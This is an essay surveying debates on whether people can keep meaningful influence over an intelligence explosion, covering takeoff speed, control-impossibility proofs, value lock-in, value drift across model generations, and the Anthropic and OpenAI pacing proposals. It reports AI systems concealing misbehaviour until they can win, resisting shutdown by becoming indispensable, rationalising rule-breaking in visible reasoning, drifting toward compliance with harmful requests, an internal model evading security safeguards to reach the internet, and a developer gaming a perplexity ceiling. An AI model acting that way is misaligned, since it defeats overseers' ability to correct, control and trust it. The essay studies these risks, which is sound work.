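Present systems are clumsy, which helps developers catch bad behaviour and study it. But simply training away whatever they catch may leave only the behaviour that is hardest to detect, and MIRI warns that penalising dangerous thoughts can drive them "underground". Good behaviour would then become weaker evidence of safety as systems became more capable.

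Researchers who agree on much else still disagree about this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 discussion with Ege Erdil of Mechanize and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, an important dispute was how well the seemingly nice behaviour of current systems predicts the behaviour of far more powerful ones.

### Whether people would be outmatched

MIRI compares a conflict with superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. You can be sure that Stockfish will win even if you don't know which moves it will play. The physicist Shahin Kaveh objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that the physical world is not a chessboard. He argues that a machine civilisation needs enormous amounts of material, which takes a long time to move, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack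 without a serious risk of detection.

MIRI accepts part of this. It says thinking 10,000 times faster does not make technology advance 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But it expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests because it would plan carefully, as designers of space probes do because each launch is expensive. It also expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which could work and multiply much faster than factories.

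Kaveh's objection is strongest against scenarios in which AI kills everyone within a few years. It gives less reason to think that people would keep their influence. A superintelligence could make itself indispensable to hospitals, power grids and armies, and wait. If nobody dared to switch it off, people would have lost control even if it had never built a factory in secret.

MIRI is less convincing when it claims that once AI can do something at all, it very soon far surpasses every human at it. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a critic pointed out that this is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Chess programs took about four decades to go from playing complete games to beating the world champion. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic", but thought the main point still held, since people usually stop being competitive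 within a handful of years once AI is competitive at all. The critic replied that those years matter a great deal, because if AI systems about as good as people exist for several years before superintelligence does, people can study them and use them for safety research and to guard against stronger systems.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known defender of this reply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano mainly argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. Before there is an AI that can transform the world, there should be one that can almost do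 so, and it will already have changed the world a great deal.

Yudkowsky has often pointed to human evolution as a counterexample. Human brains are biologically quite similar to those of chimpanzees, but only humans built cities and rockets. A small change may therefore have an enormous effect. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for skill with technology, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful and will make the easier improvements along the way.

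"Gradual" progress can still be fast by ordinary standards. Under Christiano's 2018 test, progress is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent years. Superintelligence in 2027 that quickly doubled world output would fail this test, because no four-year doubling would have come first. There would still have been a long series of increasingly capable models to learn from, so AI development can be gradual even if its effect on the economy is sudden.

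Yudkowsky denies that gradual progress solves the problem of the first critical try. In the discussion of MIRI's essay, he compares AI to a dragon somebody is raising in a city. People can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but one day it will be strong enough to burn down the city, and what they learned has to hold for the adult the first time. This is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. If two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, and people see early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, they still haven't prepared for the remaining six.

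Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on controlling untrusted AI, replied that a difference between two situations does not necessarily matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, and crash tests on a track are good evidence about cars on the road. Yudkowsky would have to show why safety methods would fail once an AI is able to take over. Shlegeris accepts that there is one obvious possible reason, that a hostile AI would choose to reveal itself only when it could win. But if developers could establish that their weaker systems were not scheming, and then increased capability in modest steps, he sees no particular reason for their methods to fail exactly when takeover becomes possible.

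Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a critical try, but thinks people can learn useful things before it. His position is more persuasive. The dragon argument shows that some risk remains however gradual the progress is, but that risk might be 5% or 95%. Its size depends on how similar successive systems are, how well people can inspect them, and whether developers stop to fix the problems they find. One participant in the discussion thought that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That is only an informed guess, but a reduction that large would mean people had a lot of influence.

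People could use the window to have AI systems work on alignment. MIRI considers this unsound because people would be trusting unaligned systems with the work meant to make AI trustworthy. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical response to the book, objects that people could trust AI with some tasks and not others, as they do with one another.

Christiano has become much more worried about the short term. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working. He wants developers to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, because a developer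 whose model could be stolen may be unable to risk a delay later. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world a decade earlier, except for the timing.

Christiano and Yudkowsky now agree that going ahead at full speed would be reckless, but they still disagree about what a delay is for. Christiano wants time to make the next few generations of models safe enough to continue, while MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers.

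### The claim that control is impossible in principle

In an August 2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence (*Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*, gustaf, 2026). Irving strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions, though, and MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle. Some computer scientists go further and argue that nobody could ever control a superintelligence.

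Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that full control is unattainable, partly because "control" can mean several incompatible things. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible car waits for a safe place, and one that guesses the passenger needs a toilet drives to a rest stop. A car that acts on its own judgment of the passenger's interests might drive to the gym instead. As the car becomes better at serving those interests, the passenger's words determine less of what it does. Yampolskiy also points out that no machine can obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying it.

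No machine can follow the order in the paradox, but nobody needs to give it. The car example is more interesting because it shows that a well-meaning AI could still take decisions away from people. But people can have meaningful influence over an AI that doesn't obey them literally. A passenger who chooses the destination and can change it still has a great deal of influence, even if the driver chooses the lane and the parking space.

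The best-known impossibility proof comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. It builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can answer this correctly for every program and every input, for the following reason:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it Halts.
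2. Write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and asks Halts whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If Halts answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Halts answers no, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own code. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, it runs forever, and if Halts answers that it will run forever, it stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

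Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine whether any program would harm people. For any program, someone could write a new one that first runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if the original stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether the original stops. No program can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist. By a more general result, Rice's theorem, no program can reliably determine whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent either.

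The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. Developers only need to know whether the particular system they are going to run is safe, and a proof about one program can be easy. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. Developers could also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if its definition of harm was right.

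People can settle many particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers. Among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, about forty five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration proved which five-state machine runs longest, after accounting for all of the roughly 17 trillion possibilities. But the problem quickly gets harder as states are added. The paper mentions a six-state machine that runs for more than 10<sup>36534</sup> steps before it stops, too many for anyone to learn that it stops by watching it.

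Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. People can still prove some things about a machine that runs arbitrary programs. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification, and later proofs showed that it stops programs from accessing memory they have no permission to use. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described, but they hold whatever those programs compute, even though nobody can tell in general which of them will ever stop.

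A proof that an AI cannot write to a certain part of memory is far from a proof that it will not harm people. MIRI points out that a superintelligence buried underground without any connections would be safe but useless. To help cure a disease, it would at least have to give advice, and the advice could do harm after people followed it. A proof of safety would have to cover those effects too, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of harm that includes them.

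## The view that choices made beforehand shape what comes after

Even if nobody could control a superintelligence once it was running, people would have decided what it was like at the start, who owned it and which laws applied to it. Similarly, a will can determine who inherits a house after its writer dies, because an executor and a court carry out the instructions. Early choices about AI would also need something to carry them forward, such as the AI systems' goals, an institution or a binding agreement. If they had it, people could have meaningful influence over an intelligence explosion that nobody could steer.

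### A century of progress in ten years

The fullest case for preparing is Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems that do research would more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

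To show what this would be like, they imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

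If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But in an intelligence explosion, people would still think, argue and hold elections at the usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would significantly affect how good the future is. A takeover by misaligned AI is one. Others would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A dictator with an automated army would not have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire. A single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Countries might race to claim resources in space, and somebody would have to decide what rights, if any, to give AI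 systems that might be conscious.

### What people cannot leave to aligned AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think alignment is not the only thing worth preparing for, because some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them, and some solutions may be available only early. A sceptic could reply that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is sometimes right. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon search much faster.

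Early in an intelligence explosion, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. Later systems could perhaps find a way to restore the balance of power, but the people who had seized power would own those systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come sooner than a takeover by AI alone, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

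Some solutions take years to put in place. Treaties, for example, can take that long to negotiate. Terms of office usually last several years, so the people in charge when progress becomes very fast will probably still be in charge while it stays fast. Researchers at AI companies can influence their employers now because the companies need them, but they would lose most of this influence once AI did the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists".

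Other solutions work only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, each has an even chance, and the winner will control everything. Each could instead accept half for certain. The average share is the same, but most leaders would much prefer the certain half, because going from half to nothing would hurt far more than going from half to everything would help. So both countries benefit from an agreement to share, but they have to make it before the race is over, because the winner would no longer have a selfish reason to sign.

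The winner would have no selfish reason to keep the agreement either. A promise to share power means little unless somebody can enforce it against a country that has just become the strongest on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible, though they hope that AI could help.

### How an early choice could last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on how earlier events happened to turn out. MacAskill looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. These conditions closely resemble the tests of difference, persistence and direction for meaningful influence, but his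 standard for persistence is much higher.

Most empires and laws have changed beyond recognition or disappeared, which seems to count against MacAskill's view. He replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel is spinning, but always ends up in one slot. Much of the change so far happened because rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove many of these causes. An AI does not age, its owner can copy it exactly, and a ruler with robot police would need fewer loyal supporters.

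MacAskill takes his most detailed mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that lock-in happens at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before it about how some feature of the world would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A government with no serious rivals could lock in a constitution as follows:

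1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AI the means to do so, for example by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AI to check that they still have the same goal.

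MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the other's AI systems. That would make a promise to share power credible, as long as they set up the system before either won.

The scheme assumes that people can align an AI with a complicated document and confirm that they have succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone will be able to do this in time, so the scheme doesn't answer their objection. Still, it is a reason to think early choices would last if alignment worked.

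Lock-in could also begin more simply, with a government that is secure for ten years using that time to secure another twenty, and then using the twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods. But if it halved the risk each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

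Bad choices could last as long as good ones, and even a well-meant lock-in could be a mistake. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's idea that science progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that could design its successors' values might end it without meaning to.

### Choosing the values of the first systems

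The most direct early choice is which values to give the first AI systems. Chalmers argued in 2010 that these values may constrain those of the systems they create, and so on up to superintelligence. For example, an AI that values scientific progress will naturally want its successors to value it too. Chalmers saw advantages in starting from simulated or enhanced human brains, because they would share our basic values, both good and bad. With any other kind of AI, people have to choose the values and find a way to instil them.

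Chalmers did not think that good values at the beginning would guarantee good values at the end. In a crisis, a well-meaning system might have to build a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. Leaving out a value could also be disastrous. If a system valued science but was indifferent to people, we could not expect people to survive in the long run. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss the proposal to make an AI want what we want before it improves beyond our control, and conclude that what we want is hard to specify because human values are so complex.

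One of Chalmers's suggestions is to give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to build the next, which could have the same aversion. This would make it less important to get everything right at the first attempt. Chalmers called the approach far from foolproof, and a competitor could leave the aversion out.

Developers now write the values they want their AI systems to have in documents called model specifications or constitutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse want these documents to settle rare but important cases ahead of time. For example, if an AI is instructed to follow both the US Constitution and the President, its developers should decide in advance what it should do when the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. They also suggest that AI systems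 could refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. Such a rule could matter a great deal if it was still in force when AI ran much of the government.

### Copying errors over fifty generations

Suppose each generation of AI keeps 99% of the previous one's intended goals. After *n* generations, the share left is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 61% after 50 generations and half after 69. If each generation keeps 99.9%, about 95% is left after 50. A difference that would be hard to notice in one generation therefore determines whether about 5% or 39% of the goals are lost after 50.

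A computer can copy a finished model without errors, so the losses in this example come from training new models or training old ones further. Error correction could reduce these losses. If a check after each generation repaired nine errors out of ten, the loss would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of the goals left after 50 generations would rise from 61% to 95%. If AI systems became better at alignment, so that an initial loss of 1% halved with each generation, about 98% of the goals would survive any number of generations.

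What people compare each model with also matters. If each model only has to be within 1% of the previous one, the series can drift far from the original while every model passes. Requiring each model to be within 1% of the original prevents this. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed method for keeping self-improving models aligned, measures drift from the original model for this reason.

The example treats goals as separate and equally important, but a system could keep 99% of what people care about and lose the part that stops it from overruling people. The example also assumes that the first system has all the intended goals. If it started with only 80% of them, about 48% would be left after 50 generations at the higher rate of loss.

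The losses may not be constant or independent either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how an AI that judges new models could drift. If developers keep updating the judge with outputs it has already approved, its blind spots may get worse each round. Training can also push every generation in the same direction, for example towards finishing tasks and away from asking for permission. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a new system takes over choosing successors, people have to recheck whatever they had established about the old one.

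Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that errors built up from a harmless start. They took 20 harmful requests that a model refused or answered safely, and trained the model to answer them as it would have if it had also seen a short cue, such as "Excellent". The updated model became the teacher for the next round. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, one model's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and another's rose from 26% to 94%. The cue "I like Owls" also had a strong effect, while "Do not help with my request" did not.

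These rounds were small updates to a single model rather than new generations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported results from the stage of training at which the models behaved worst. Randomly chosen harmless questions did not have the effect, though some specially selected ones did. Even so, the rate of loss in this experiment was far higher than 1%, and nobody had tried to make the models worse.

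### Experiments on whether trained values survive

Other experiments tested whether values that developers train into a model survive later training. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make a model more honest, cautious and open to correction. They then trained it and a comparison model to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers got much worse, though somewhat less so than the comparison model's. Its score on a general alignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. The earlier training seems to have limited how far the damage spread. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so it is unclear whether training in good behaviour made the difference or whether any reinforcement learning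 would have.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, got a more worrying result. They trained a small model on a constitution with five rules, including one to avoid harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through the reward training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that had never seen the constitution. By the end, the two were about equal. A version trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the rule itself did not explain the delay.

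The constitution still affected the model's reasoning. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without the constitution did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. An overseer who read the first model's reasoning might therefore see a lot of concern for rules in a model that had stopped following them. Some values lasted better. After the same training, the model with the constitution lied barely more than before, while the model without it had a larger increase in lying.

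The timing of the original training may matter too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that further training quickly erases behaviour a model learned late, while behaviour from pretraining, the first and longest stage, is far more robust. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) partly supports this. Models that had learned values from the beginning still did best on tests of those values after extra training on chemistry texts. But early training gave no clear protection against prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their success rate rose from about 2% to 20–60% after the extra training. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

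That form of error correction took few resources, but somebody had to keep the old examples and choose to use them. All these experiments cover a few rounds of training at most, so nobody can infer a rate of loss over 50 generations from them. They do suggest that values usually need upkeep. A developer that wants its choice of values to last should probably put as much effort into the checks and data it passes on as into the values themselves, and whoever runs the later training still has to want to use them.

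### Would wiser successors reach the same values anyway?

The values people give early AI systems would matter much less if all sufficiently wise systems ended up with the same values. Chalmers traces this possibility to Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence makes a system more rational, an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion. Any bad values people gave the first systems would disappear as the systems came to understand more, but any special loyalty to people might disappear too.

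David Hume held that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. On this view, a system could be extremely intelligent and want almost anything. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. It is easy to give current models arbitrary preferences. The constitution that Khursheed and colleagues used also included a preference for six cheeses common in America over six European ones, and the model almost always showed that preference. This is only weak evidence for Hume, because a Kantian would expect a much wiser system to see that there was no reason for the preference.

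Early choices may also matter if Kant was right. A system might learn what is right without caring about it, unless understanding morality is itself motivating. Convergence also requires somebody to reflect and act on the result. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely to reflect, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. People might also use future technology to make their own beliefs immune to argument. Wise successors might converge only after a war or a takeover that different early choices would have prevented.

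Suppose there is a 30% chance that all paths lead to the same values, and that otherwise a good early choice would raise the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. On average, the choice then raises that chance by 3.5 points. The objection reduces the value of early choices in proportion to how likely convergence is, but they would be worthless only if convergence were certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is far from certain. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), they argue that even futures directed by people could differ enormously in value.

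### Knowing which early choices help

A harder objection to answer is that nobody can tell which early choices would help. Someone in 1925 who tried to prepare for the next hundred years could not have planned for nuclear weapons or the internet, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of the coming challenges are just as hard to foresee. Their own proposals show how unclear the right choice can be. They would like the intelligence explosion to be slower, and they suggest starting it earlier as one way to achieve this, while many people who share that goal would recommend delaying it. Their reasoning is that if researchers found better algorithms now, fewer would be left to discover once AI took over the research, so the fastest phase might be less extreme.

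In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that the actions he lists "aren't deeply vetted". *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response to the series, concludes that many of them may have no effect but that they should help on average if early choices do last. That average depends on how likely each measure is to help or harm. A measure with a 20% chance of making a good outcome three percentage points more likely and a 10% chance of making it three points less likely raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.3 points on average. If both chances are 15%, the average effect is zero. For most of the measures, nobody has data that could distinguish these cases, so supporters have to rely on arguments about how each one would work.

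The arguments are stronger for some measures than for others. It is easy to explain why a rule that stops one person from taking control of an army of robots would make a dictatorship less likely, but much harder to say whether a particular law on property in space would do good a thousand years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour measures that would help with unforeseen problems, such as giving officials reliable AI advisers and training in how to use them.

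MacAskill also points out that few people apply the objection consistently. Many who think we can't predictably improve the far future still want to prevent a takeover by AI. But an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is judging that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another. They then need to explain why we can make that judgement about AI but not about a permanent dictatorship.

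People who cannot tell which lasting choice is best could still try to delay making it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, because whoever reached a system first might be able to keep it forever. Countries could make this agreement before anyone knows how to divide up the galaxy.

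## The view that people can steer while AI systems are improving themselves

A choice made before an intelligence explosion has to suit systems that nobody has seen yet. People who can still act during the process can test each new system before deciding what to do with it. They might slow the process, stop it at a certain level, reduce its computing power, or set the AI systems to work on safety.

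The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for steering on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether its developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

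Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he says neither point shows that careful developers can make superintelligence safe. This is a fair objection to Amodei's optimism, though the case for steering requires only a foreseeable and lasting improvement in the odds, which is much less than Amodei claims.

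### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible and would also be a mistake, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. His first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, instead called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for work on preventing risks to keep up.

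The second essay outlines a law. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that a company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) or using one internally. Outsiders would test the models, and some evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. The government could stop a company from training or using a system that did not meet safety requirements. The company would also have to wait before using a new model to help build later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could extend this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

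The wait interrupts RSI after a developer finishes a better model but before that model starts work on its successor. Normally, the developer can immediately put thousands of copies to work. Under Amodei's rule, people could study the new model, but older models would have to carry on the research. This would give people time to find faults before the new model can pass them on by writing training code, producing training data or judging the next model's answers.

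How much a waiting period helps depends on how long the faults take to find. Suppose testers would need ten days to find one fault in a new model, forty to find another, and two hundred to find a third. They would find only the first during a 14-day wait, and the first two during a 90-day wait. They would miss the third in both cases, unless the regulator had some reason to extend the wait. They would also miss the faults of a model that could behave well for as long as it was being tested.

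Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on developers to balance safety against investors' demands and competition. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer. During the wait, Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and alignment research if it considers the model safe enough for internal use.

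The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and related work, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the lead.

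So competition still leaves developers some choice about their pace. It is harder to say whether the delay passes the test of difference. The number of security fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the faults were, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay.

A waiting rule could also fail because of how people define its terms. Somebody has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and which research is meant to improve later models. A developer could release a series of small upgrades, none of which seems large enough to trigger the wait. An agent that speeds up a safety experiment may also find a trick that speeds up all training. If the developer makes these decisions alone, the rule depends on the developer's good faith, so the evaluators inside the company matter at least as much as the length of the wait.

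### A ceiling on how far AI may exceed people

A speed limit allows capability to keep rising indefinitely, as long as it rises slowly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that people must instead limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and none would pass the next threshold before showing that its safeguards were good enough. Altman adds, in a statement quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits can rise as people become more confident in the safety measures and as human abilities grow.

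Altman and Brockman want a limit on superintelligence even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If people cannot follow a system's reasons, they can only accept or reject its advice, and they have little basis for rejecting it if the system's past advice has always been good.

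A ceiling requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* over all the tokens is the loss, *L*, and the perplexity is 2<sup>*L*</sup>.

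Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The values of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* are 1 and 3, so the loss is 2 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The loss is also the average number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need to store text using the model's predictions. For this reason, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

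Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November so that developers could start comparing theirs. One advantage of perplexity is that a model cannot predict the next line of a proof or a program very well without having learned something about mathematics or programming. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. Perplexity also lets people agree on a number without guessing which dangerous skill will appear first.

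But the number doesn't show how a model compares with people. Language models overtook humans at predicting the next word years ago, so the scale has no obvious point at which AI becomes too far ahead. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where this threshold is, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. "Stop when you can no longer monitor the system" is a sensible rule, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in concluding that the proposal amounts to having no limits. But until somebody turns the rule into a test, a developer could break it without anyone being able to prove it.

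OpenAI has at least shown that it can interrupt its own work. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company says the delay put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was reacting to something that had already gone wrong, whereas the ceiling is supposed to take effect earlier.

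Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes Pachocki's proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it measures only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave well, and none of this affects the pretraining loss.

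*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

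Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used downloadable models to measure how much progress would continue under such a ceiling. Among reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading developers, which Ivanov is not sure of, a ceiling on perplexity would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. The effect could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

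Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but others would be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden.

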